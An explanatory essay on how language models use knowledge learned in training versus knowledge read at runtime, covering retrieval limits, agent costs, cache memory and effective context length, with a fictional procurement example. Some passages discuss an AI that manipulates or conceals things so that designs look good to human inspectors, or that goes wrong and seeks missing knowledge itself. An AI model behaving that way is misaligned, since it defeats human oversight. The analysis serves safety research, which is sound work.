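# Knowledge acquired at runtime and knowledge learned in training: friction, cost, limits and what they mean for safety

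## Two ways a language model can know something

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and for every new token it calculates which one is likely to come next. That calculation depends on the text the model is currently processing and on its weights (also known as parameters), which are the numbers, usually billions of them, set by training. A model can therefore know a fact in two ways. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can produce from its weights alone. Runtime knowledge is what a user, a search engine or some other tool places in the text, where the model can use it without any change to its weights.

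Developers who build on language models have a practical reason to ask how well reading a document can replace training on it, because keeping a manual in a database is much easier than training a model on it. The question also matters for safety. Some researchers propose leaving certain subjects out of a model's training entirely, and the value of doing so depends on what the model can still do when someone gives it the missing documents.

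### What training leaves in the weights

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm makes small changes to the weights to reduce the errors. Facts end up in the weights because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them one by one, and much of the detail is lost.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process under controlled conditions. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They then trained a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on these biographies. They tested the model with wordings it had not seen for the person in question, so a correct answer showed that it knew the fact and had not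 just memorised a sentence. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. It began to link names with facts only after this plateau. During the plateau, the model was building the internal route it would later use to recall those facts, and the plateau disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage.

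A model recalls a fact learned in training in roughly three steps. An early attention layer gathers the tokens of a name into a single representation. The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then produce whatever training has associated with that representation. Finally, a late attention layer picks out the relevant attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews research that supports this picture, including experiments in which researchers intervened on a model's internal activity and found that it stores such associations mainly in feed-forward layers near the middle of the network.

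Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on chosen data. It also changes the weights, so what it adds is parametric knowledge, but it works differently from a short pretraining run. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old biographies into the new data repaired only part of the damage. The experiments used tiny models and isolated facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large systems. Fine-tuned models can also fail to use facts they have learned. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a "Knowing–Using Gap", in which a fine-tuned model can state which country a city lies in but still fail a question about the capital of that city's country. Longer fine-tuning closes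 the gap only in some cases.

Many experiments that compare "training" with reading test only fine-tuning, because pretraining a model from scratch costs far more. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two forms of fine-tuning. Continual pretraining carries on next-token prediction over new raw text and tends to work poorly for sparse or very recent facts. Supervised fine-tuning uses question-and-answer pairs, and the model may learn the format of the answers instead of their content. Evidence that reading beats either form does not show that it beats pretraining on thousands of documents about a subject.

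### What reading puts in the context

The context is all the text a model can draw on while it works: instructions, the user's question, documents, and its own output so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents (the datastore) or the web during a task and placing the results in the context. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, treat pretraining and retrieval as competing uses for the same documents. They note that a model may invent facts when it relies on its weights, and that a search may return irrelevant or misleading pages. They compare models with people, who tend to internalise reasoning skills and leave facts to books and notes.

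A transformer uses its context through attention. For each token $i$ it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both of them lists of numbers, and for the position $t$ that it is working on it computes a query $q_t$. It compares the query with every key and returns a weighted average of the values, in which close matches count most:

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j\cdot q_t/\sqrt{d})}\,v_i$$

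Here $d$ is the length of a key. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, show that a simple feed-forward layer has nearly the same form. With input $x$ and $m$ stored pairs, it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\,k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Feed-forward layers and attention both look up values by key. In a feed-forward layer, the keys and values are weights set during training, which normally stay fixed afterwards. In attention, the model computes the keys and values from the text and holds them in a working memory, the key–value cache, which it discards when the job ends.

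Zhong and colleagues estimate that a model looks up items more accurately in its context than in its weights. They calculate how much noise the other stored items add when the model looks up one of them. The ratio of noise to signal is about $N/e^{2(\sqrt{d}-1)}$ for attention over $N$ items with keys of length $d$, and about $N/2d$ for feed-forward layers. With 100,000 tokens in the context and keys of length 128, the attention formula gives roughly one part in ten thousand. The calculation assumes that the keys are statistically independent, which is not true of the clauses of a rulebook, since many of them are near-copies. Still, it gives no reason to think that plain lookup is the weak point of runtime knowledge.

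In real models, a small share of attention heads seems to do much of this copying. These *retrieval heads*, which find an earlier token and copy it, typically make up less than 5 per cent of all attention heads, according to the research that *DySCO* (2026) builds on. But models often ignore a supplied passage when it conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

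That makes it hard to tell from an answer alone where the knowledge came from. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts anything in the answer that the context entails as contextual knowledge and the rest as parametric. This rule is workable, but it counts facts as contextual even when the model could have produced them without the context. A cleaner method is to ask the same questions twice, once without a text containing the answers (a closed-book test) and once with it (an open-book test). The difference between the two scores shows how much the text contributed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built such a pair of tests from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, with questions that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

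### Why leave a subject out

The most obvious reason to keep some knowledge out of training is to prevent misuse. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more transmissible can't explain it to a user who asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists curation of training data among the first lines of defence, on the grounds that some kinds of data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

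Another motive concerns the conduct of the system itself. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post by Kumar and Garrabrant, imagines an advanced AI that designs a new city's mass transit system. Its trial designs look sensible, and it gives good arguments for them. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has also learned what people approve of, a design can look good without being good, and human inspection is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the material. They also worry that a system that goes wrong because of a bug can do more harm if it has an accurate picture of human psychology, which manipulation and concealment require.

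The same reasoning applies to knowledge of institutions as to knowledge of minds. A technical assistant might know hydraulics, structural engineering and control systems, but not how public bodies make decisions, how markets set prices or how operators run water and power networks. It could still design and calculate. The hope is that it would be poor at planning anything that depended on obtaining money, permits or influence, whether a malicious user asked for the plan or the assistant produced it through a fault of its own.

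*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence but has no goals and almost no freedom to act. Restricting a model's knowledge is instead an attempt to limit its intelligence. But the paper defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and leaving documents out of training removes some knowledge without reducing the model's ability to acquire more.

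Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that a system with no model of people is hard to put to good use, and that almost any task carries traces of the people who set it. A transit network, for example, is for passengers. Engineering texts often refer to regulators, budgets and contractors, so a model meant to lack knowledge of institutions will still pick up some of it. Letting the assistant read about what it lacks restores much of the lost usefulness, but perhaps also the danger.

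### A pumping station and a manual

Suppose a town's water utility has to replace a failing pumping station. Its engineering assistant can size the pumps, but its training data included no documents on public procurement, the rules under which public bodies buy goods and works. It doesn't know how the utility may lawfully award the contract, though it can read the utility's procurement manual, which is 100,000 tokens long, or about 75,000 words. (The town, manual and rules are fictional.) Someone who expects this assistant to do worse than one that learned procurement in training may be making any of four claims.

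The claim about cost is that runtime knowledge is slower and more expensive to use. An assistant with the rules in its weights could start answering immediately. This assistant has to find the manual and process some or all of it first. Unless the operator pays to keep the key–value cache, it has to process the same pages again next week.

The depth claim is that a model can find a rule without being able to apply it. The manual allows the utility to negotiate directly with a single supplier when a breakdown threatens public health, provided that the utility could not have foreseen the breakdown. The assistant has access to this rule and quotes it word for word. It then recommends direct negotiation, although the maintenance log in the same context shows three years of falling output at the station. The assistant does not recognize that this decline made the breakdown foreseeable.

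According to the integration claim, a model may apply each piece of runtime knowledge correctly and still fail to combine it with the rest. Suppose a rule requires an open tender for contracts above €200,000, and an assistant plans three contracts for one project: pumps for €150,000, pipework for €120,000 and controls for €90,000. It checks each against the threshold and concludes that none needs a tender. But another rule, a hundred pages later, treats contracts for the same project as one, and together these come to €360,000. A model may also fail to combine runtime knowledge with parametric knowledge. Suppose the rules forbid specifications that favour one manufacturer, and a drawing specifies a pump flange that only one firm makes. The model reads the rule at runtime but knows about the firm from training, and it needs both to notice the problem.

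The last claim, about amount, is that a model can take in only so much at once. The manual may fit in the window, but the national statute, the court rulings and the utility's old tender files may not fit alongside it, and then something has to select what the model sees. A model's effective context length, the length of input up to which it does a given task about as well as on short input, may also be much shorter than its advertised window.

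Each of these four claims can be true or false independently of the others. Reading might take little compute but produce shallow understanding, or it might be thorough but far too slow. An open-book question that a layperson could answer from the abstract tests access but hardly tests depth, and tests integration even less. All four claims also compare runtime knowledge with knowledge learned in training. Models misapply rules they learned in training too, so an assistant's mistake with the emergency clause is evidence against runtime knowledge only if a similar model that had learned procurement in pretraining would have avoided it. Few experiments include that control.

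### Friction and barriers

Each claim has a mild reading, in which the model faces friction, and a severe one, in which it faces a barrier. Friction is the added time, money and chance of failure when a model has to find and read knowledge before using it. A barrier prevents the model from using the knowledge, however much time or money someone spends. A company choosing between training and retrieval cares mostly about friction. When someone leaves a subject out of training to make a model safer, the amount of protection depends on whether the omission creates friction or a barrier, since friction deters a casual user more than a patient one.

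Friction can be very large. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from pretraining data and report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest models, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered data could match the filtered one on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the training compute. The slowdown measures the friction caused by missing parametric knowledge. It doesn't show what the filtered model could do with a medical textbook in its context.

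Failure rates are harder to classify because their effect depends largely on whether anyone can check the result. Suppose the assistant gets a procurement question right one time in five. Ten independent attempts will then include at least one right answer with a probability of about 89 per cent. If someone can recognise a right answer, the weakness only means paying for ten attempts. If nobody can, ten answers are little better than one. The utility may be unable to tell which answer is right, since the first competent check of its tender could come months later, when a losing bidder goes to court.

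## Finding and reading: the time and money each use takes

The utility's assistant can make ten attempts at a procurement question only if the manual is already in its context. To get it there, the assistant has to notice that it lacks information, form a query, find the right document and read it. If it is drawing up a schedule for the new pumping station and nobody has mentioned procurement, it has to suspect that the law limits how a public utility picks a supplier. It then has to think of a search such as "public contract award threshold", choose the current manual over an outdated edition and a consultant's sales page, and read 100,000 tokens.

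### Steps that parametric knowledge skips

An assistant that learned procurement in pretraining skips these steps. Its feed-forward layers run on every token, so whatever it learned to associate with "municipal" and "contract" can shape the schedule without the assistant deciding to look anything up. It might allow several months for a tender even though the user asked only about pumps. Attention also runs on every token, so a document has the same advantage, but only once somebody has put it in the context.

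In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) suggest that knowledge in the weights may help most with complex or indirect questions, where simple retrieval does poorly, but they did not test this against a retrieval system. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, which every mainstream model has seen several times in pretraining. It answered 7 per cent correctly from memory and 66 per cent with the right article in its context, so for facts like these even a rather poor search does better than the model's memory.

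The chance that runtime knowledge arrives at all is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P=p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{query}}\times p_{\text{find}}\times p_{\text{read}}$$

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.45, so the whole sequence fails more than half the time even though each step is likely to succeed.

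Failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and the assistant can tell when it has failed, the expected cost of a success is $c/p$. In the example, the last three steps all succeed about half the time, so a success costs about twice as much as an attempt. Four attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 94 per cent. This assumes the attempts are independent, but an assistant that doesn't know the right technical term may write the same poor query four times.

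Retrying doesn't help when an assistant fails to detect a gap in its knowledge, because it never makes the first search. In this example, the total therefore can't rise above 90 per cent, however much the utility spends.

### How searches go wrong

Much modern retrieval relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and turns the query into another. The system returns the $k$ documents whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that this design has a limit. Take $n$ documents, and require that for every possible set of $k$ of them there is some query that ranks exactly that set on top, with scores at least $2\gamma$ above those of all other documents. Then the vectors need at least this many dimensions:

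$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Each set of documents needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around them therefore don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them.

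With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million documents, sets of ten documents need embeddings with at least 52 dimensions, and sets of a thousand need at least 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. So the theorem alone does not prevent a user from retrieving ten documents.

In practice, the limit is tighter. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test queries, which is the best possible case because no model has to derive the vectors from text. They still needed more than 18 dimensions to cover all pairs among 100 documents, where the theorem requires 4. They estimate that vectors of 1,024 dimensions can't cover every pair in collections beyond about 4 million documents, but this figure is rough because it is extrapolated from much smaller cases.

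They also built a dataset, LIMIT, to see whether real embedding models fail on easy questions. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has two right documents, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the right documents into their first 100 results. When the researchers cut the collection to those 46 documents, the models still couldn't reliably put both right ones in the top 20. Training one of the models on similar examples barely helped.

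The theorem does not explain all of this, because 12 dimensions are enough to solve the 46-document version and the models have hundreds or thousands. The way they turn language into vectors must also contribute. BM25, a much older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, against 39 per cent for one of the embedding models. An assistant that has never studied procurement is likely to run into this mismatch in wording. It may search for "pump only one company makes" when the manual's heading is "restrictive technical specifications".

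Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents at once. A model that can read the whole collection doesn't need to search it, but few useful collections are small enough for that.

Some searches fail because recognising the right document takes reasoning. A programmer might want to find other problems that can be solved with the same technique, though their wording has nothing in common. *BRIGHT* (2024) collects searches of this type and scores them by nDCG@10, which gives credit for each relevant document in the first ten results, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the total for an ideal ranking. Published scores are usually this ratio multiplied by 100. The best retriever scored 24.3 when the benchmark appeared, and still scored below 30 when a language model added its reasoning to the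 query before the search.

A single search still does poorly on such tasks. In *DecisionRank* (2026), a newer retriever with reasoning added to its queries scored 30.56 before a second model reordered the results. A language model that searches, looks at the results and searches again does much better. The best system in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), which used GPT-5.4-mini, scored 53.36. That is still far from an ideal ranking, and it requires several tool calls instead of a plain retriever's one.

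### Current browsing agents

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that take persistent browsing to find. Its successor BrowseComp-Plus, which *Jais 3* (2026) describes, uses 830 of these questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every model searches the same material. Both cover every step of the chain except the first, noticing that there is something to look for, because the question makes that obvious.

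The strongest agents now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5 per cent for the model of that name, released in September 2026, and 90.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, scored 92.2 per cent. Developers report most of these scores themselves, but their figures look about right, since OpenRouter's own comparison in August 2026 measured 89.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with a budget of 25 search turns.

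These agents don't need a very good search engine, because they can notice that one wording has failed and try another. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), the most accurate combination on BrowseComp-Plus was GPT-5.5 with plain BM25. Weak models do badly at this kind of search. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model answered 4.4 per cent of BrowseComp-Plus, and 7.7 per cent after training in search. But size isn't decisive. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model, with 84.0 per cent on BrowseComp, though its developer allowed it up to 1,500 turns per question.

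Much of the success comes from using more search tokens. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that runs several search agents in parallel and combines what they find. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.0 per cent with 0.4 million search tokens to 86.2 per cent with 25.6 million, and was still rising. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives about 0.7 million tokens per correct answer with the smaller budget and about 30 million with the larger. The questions that a small budget leaves unanswered are the hard ones, which take far more tokens than average.

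All of these models also know a lot before they search. They can guess which decade, country or profession a clue refers to, and they know the words a relevant page would use. A score of 90 per cent therefore doesn't show how well the same model would search for information on a subject that its developer had removed from its training. Without that knowledge, the model would find it harder to form queries and recognise a good result. It would also find it harder to notice that it lacked the knowledge, and BrowseComp doesn't measure this ability.

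### Practice that nobody wrote down

Search can return only what somebody has written down and made searchable. For example, the regional water authority might turn down emergency applications unless an engineer phones first. Even if everyone in the trade knows this, a search won't find it unless a document mentions it. The assistant could ask the utility's procurement officer, who would supply the fact as runtime knowledge, but somebody has to think of the question and then wait for the answer.

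Training on text has the same limitation, since a model can't learn from documents that don't exist. But training has an advantage when a practice can be seen only by comparing many documents. For example, the manual may allow four months for a tender, while the dates on several hundred award notices imply seven, although none of them states that figure. A model trained on those notices could learn the pattern along with everything else. Zucchet and colleagues' small model learned general statistics first. To learn the pattern at runtime, the assistant would need to doubt the manual's figure, collect the notices and compare their dates. Each notice is easy to retrieve, but the assistant has no particular reason to retrieve hundreds.

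### Paying once or paying every time

Putting knowledge into the weights costs money once, and reading costs money at every use. If training costs $T$ and reading adds $r$ to the cost of each use, training becomes the cheaper choice after

$$N^{*}=\frac{T}{r}$$

uses. Here $r$ includes the searches that fail. It doesn't include the cost of writing the answer, which a model has to pay wherever its knowledge comes from.

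For the procurement manual, $r$ can be calculated from the price of input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so reading the 100,000-token manual once costs $0.40 and reading it 10,000 times costs $4,000. Prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the key–value cache between requests, makes repeated use much cheaper. Storing the manual for five minutes costs $0.50, slightly more than one plain reading, but each later use costs only $0.02 and restarts the five minutes. If the gaps between questions are never longer than that, 10,000 uses cost about $200.

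| Model | One reading, no cache | 10,000 readings, no cache | 10,000 readings, cache kept alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 | $500 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $4,000 | about $200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $8,000 | about $201 |
| Claude Opus 4 (older model) | $1.50 | $15,000 | about $1,500 |

Caching saves money only when the uses come close together. If the utility asks one question a day, the cache expires before the next question, and 10,000 uses cost $5,000 with caching and $4,000 without. The Haiku figures use the higher rate that Anthropic charges for prompts over 100,000 tokens, because the manual plus a question is just over that length. Cutting a few pages from the manual would reduce the price to a fifth.

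If the assistant doesn't yet have the document, the search also costs money. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. It estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens, which cost another cent to read with Opus 5.5. Looking up a simple fact therefore costs about two cents. A research paper of 125,000 tokens costs $0.50 to read, so opening the wrong paper wastes much more money than a failed search.

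The cost of training is harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues had a model rewrite Wikipedia articles in many forms, such as paraphrases, quizzes and links to related facts, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 4 billion or so words for 20,000 steps. Llama then answered 66 per cent of the obscure questions correctly, compared with 16 per cent after fine-tuning on the plain articles. Generating that much text would cost about $2,700 at Haiku 5.5's list price for output, before any training. A single manual would need less text, but somebody would also have to test the result.

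Suppose the utility's total cost is $5,000. It would break even after 12,500 uncached readings with Opus 5.5, or after 250,000 cached ones. If the town revises its manual every year, the utility has to reach that number within the year, which means about 34 questions a day without caching or 685 with it. A town is unlikely to have that many questions about its procurement manual. A developer whose model serves millions of people can spread the cost of one pretraining run across all of them. This difference is a good reason to train a model on general procurement law and leave the town's own rules in a document.

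The break-even formula also assumes that the trained model answers as well as the reading model. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, both scored 66 per cent on the Wikipedia questions, but on a benchmark of questions about company accounts, the trained model scored 27 per cent and the reading model 44. Training also gets harder as the body of knowledge grows. When the researchers extended their method to all of Wikipedia, training took 8 trillion tokens, and the model scored 23.5 per cent on a related set of obscure questions.

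Storing the collection that a system searches adds some cost, as does the server memory that a long context takes up. The collection may not need to be very large, though. Singh and colleagues found that, in the median case, a collection with one token per model parameter gave 91 per cent of the largest gain they measured.

### Minutes, tokens and repeated reading

Search agents are slower than a model that starts answering at once. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that a single run on BrowseComp-Plus took about 565 seconds per question with GLM-4.7-Flash and 393 seconds with Qwen3.5-122B, both open models, and cost about three cents. Eight runs in parallel cost eight times as much, but with GLM-4.7-Flash they took only 47 per cent longer than one.

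Stronger models cost more. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, running GPT-5.5 with BM25 on all of BrowseComp-Plus cost $291.60, or about 35 cents per question. The systems in that comparison averaged between 15.2 and 73.8 tool calls per question. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) tests only 100 of the benchmark's 830 questions because of the expense, and stops each attempt after an hour, or an hour and a half for one system.

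Very thorough agents use far more. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), GPT-5 directs a group of helper agents and uses an average of 491 steps and 21.75 million tokens per BrowseComp question. Most of these tokens are repeats, because the model receives the growing record of its work again at each step. Without the repeats, the total is 5.18 million. If all the tokens were priced as Opus 5.5 input, a question would cost $87 without caching, or about $30 if a cache served all the repeats.

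Some of the friction comes from search providers rather than the model. The first search provider that ArcticSwarm used failed on 35.1 per cent of the distinct queries. Two backup providers answered nearly all of those, leaving 2.2 per cent with no result.

### Does cost protect?

When a subject is left out of a model's training, the cost of supplying it at runtime may discourage people from using it, but falling prices weaken that deterrent. One reading of the manual costs $1.50 with Claude Opus 4 and $0.40 with Opus 5.5, while the price of a cached reading has fallen from $0.15 to $0.02. Newer Claude models divide the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*, so the real savings are a little smaller, at about 65 per cent for an uncached reading and 83 per cent for a cached one.

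Notes reduce the cost further. After one reading, the assistant could write 2,000 tokens of notes on the rules that matter to the utility, and consulting them would cost less than a cent. OpenAI describes an experimental note-taking feature for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its programming tool. The feature lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when the context fills up. OpenAI presents it as an improvement on repeated summaries, which can lose details. The utility's notes could lose details too. If they include the emergency rule but omit its condition about foreseeable breakdowns, the assistant will apply the rule incorrectly.

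A single valuable task can justify almost any of these costs. The three contracts for the pumping station came to €360,000, and even an $87 search costs well under 0.1% of that. The most expensive Argus run used 25.6 million search tokens per question, which would cost about $100 at the uncached price of Opus 5.5. Spending $100 and waiting an hour would probably not deter someone with a serious plan, lawful or not.

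Cost matters more when each use is worth little. A million questions at 35 cents each would cost $350,000, which could rule out a business that earns a few cents per answer, or a fraud that depends on huge numbers of small attempts. Delay matters too, because an assistant that has to respond to a pressure surge in the network has no time for a seven-minute search. Both the cost and the delay fall once somebody has found the right document and cached it.

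Cheap reading can replace the earlier steps. At $0.02 per use, the utility can attach the manual to every request, so the assistant no longer has to detect that it lacks information, form a query or find the document. Somebody still has to choose the manual, and a person who wants help with procurement, or with evading its rules, knows which one to attach. An assistant that goes wrong through a fault of its own has nobody to choose the document for it, so it still has to identify what information it lacks. Attaching every document that might matter would remove that obstacle too, but the context window of Opus 5.5 holds a million tokens, or about ten such manuals, and paying more doesn't make it larger.

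## How much a model can hold in context

Three things limit how much a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 can use at once. The first is its context window. The second is its effective context length, which is often much shorter and varies with the task. For example, a model may still find a quotation in an input that is too long for it to reason about reliably. The third is the memory and computation that long inputs need.

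Developers have quickly raised the maximum context window they advertise. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, so it fits in the larger window with about 297,000 tokens to spare.

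An effective length only makes sense for a particular task and a particular tolerance. If $A(\ell)$ is the model's accuracy with $\ell$ tokens of extra text in the context, and $\delta$ is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept, then

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\max\{L : A(\ell)\ge A(0)-\delta\ \text{ for all }\ \ell\le L\}$$

The utility might find that its assistant quotes rules reliably from 500,000 tokens but applies them reliably only from 20,000. (Both figures are invented.)

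### Memory and computation

The size of a conventional key–value cache, in bytes, is

$$M=2\times n_{\text{layers}}\times n_{\text{kv}}\times d_{\text{head}}\times b\times T$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each attention layer has several heads, which run lookups in parallel, and $n_{\text{kv}}$ is the number of heads with their own keys and values. Each key is $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers long, each number takes $b$ bytes, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

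*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a current open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with 40 layers and a window of a million tokens. For a conventional model with 40 layers, 8 key–value heads, keys of length 128 and two bytes per number, the formula gives $2\times40\times8\times128\times2=163{,}840$ bytes per token. The formula doesn't apply to the DeepSeek model itself because its cache is too heavily compressed.

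| Design | Per token | Procurement manual (100,000 tokens) | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | about 389,000 bytes | 39 GB | 389 GB |
| Conventional model with 40 layers | 163,840 bytes | 16.4 GB | 164 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.089 GB | 0.89 GB |

The figure for DeepSeek's first model comes from the developer's statement that the cache per token has shrunk 437-fold since then. The 890 bytes exclude a small store for the most recent tokens, which stays the same size regardless of input length. For comparison, the desktop machine that Belcak and colleagues used for local tests has about 109 GB free for a model and its cache together. A provider also needs a separate cache for every user with a different document.

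Much of the saving comes from merging neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, describes some layers that combine groups of tokens into single cache entries, score these entries quickly, and run full attention only on the highest-scoring ones. These layers compress four to one, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Other layers compress by up to 128 to one, according to vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, but attend to every entry. DeepSeek-V4 also uses one list of numbers as both key and value, which halves the memory. The newer model also shares cache entries between layers and stores each number in four bits.

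Attention also takes computation. When a conventional model reads $T$ tokens, each head makes $T(T+1)/2$ comparisons, because it compares every token with itself and all earlier ones. That is about 5 billion comparisons for the manual and 500 billion for a million tokens, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Attending to only a few selected entries avoids most of this work. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

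Long contexts still make other current models expensive to run. Belcak and colleagues measured how fast graphics processors could run three open models and calculated the cost from one provider's hourly rental price. An output token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Larger caches leave room for fewer requests at once. Users rarely notice the higher cost, since most providers charge the same price per token at any context length.

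Merging tokens could blur details such as a threshold or a date. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from four-bit storage. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens. Both are the developer's own results.

### How much fits in the weights

Researchers have measured the capacity of weights in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

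If these estimates hold for a model as large as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its 552 billion main parameters can store between 1.1 and 2 trillion bits. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million-token context holds at most 17 million bits. On the lower estimate, the weights can store about 65,000 times as much.

The weights also have to hold information from much more text. DeepSeek trained this model on 45 trillion tokens, enough to fill its window 45 million times. The weights' capacity works out to between 0.02 and 0.05 bits per training token, far too little to keep the wording of most documents. The cache has 7,120 bits for each token, over 400 times as many as the token itself can carry, because it stores the results of the model's processing as well as the token's identity. A model may therefore have learned a lot about procurement law in training,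 yet need the manual in its context to quote a clause exactly.

When a developer leaves one subject out of the training data, the size of the context window matters relative to the literature on that subject. If the procurement documents left out came to 10 billion tokens (another invented figure), they would fill a million-token window 10,000 times. But a model working on a single tender might need only the manual, the statute and a few rulings.

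### Accuracy can fall with length alone

A model that reads a long document may miss the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length hurts performance even when the model finds everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence, such as a case description, and a question about it. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler between them. The problems came from four tasks: adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and programming.

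To check retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent.

Du and colleagues report drops ranging from 13.9 to 85 per cent. The largest was Llama's on the addition task, where its score fell from 96 to 11 per cent, although its recitation also worsened by 17 points. Their detailed results also include some smaller drops, such as 12.3 points for Llama on school mathematics. Much of the decline came at relatively short input lengths. With a tolerance of five points, Llama's effective length was below 7,500 tokens on all four tasks, less than 6 per cent of its 128,000-token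 window.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, because essays might distract a model. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, Llama still lost between 7 and 48 points, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost between 11 and 30. In one example, a model correctly used the evidence to work out that $x_2$ was 100, but its output then stated that $x_2+46$ couldn't be calculated without the value of $x_2$. When the researchers put all the spaces first and the evidence right next to the question, the losses at this length fell to between 7 and 20 points.

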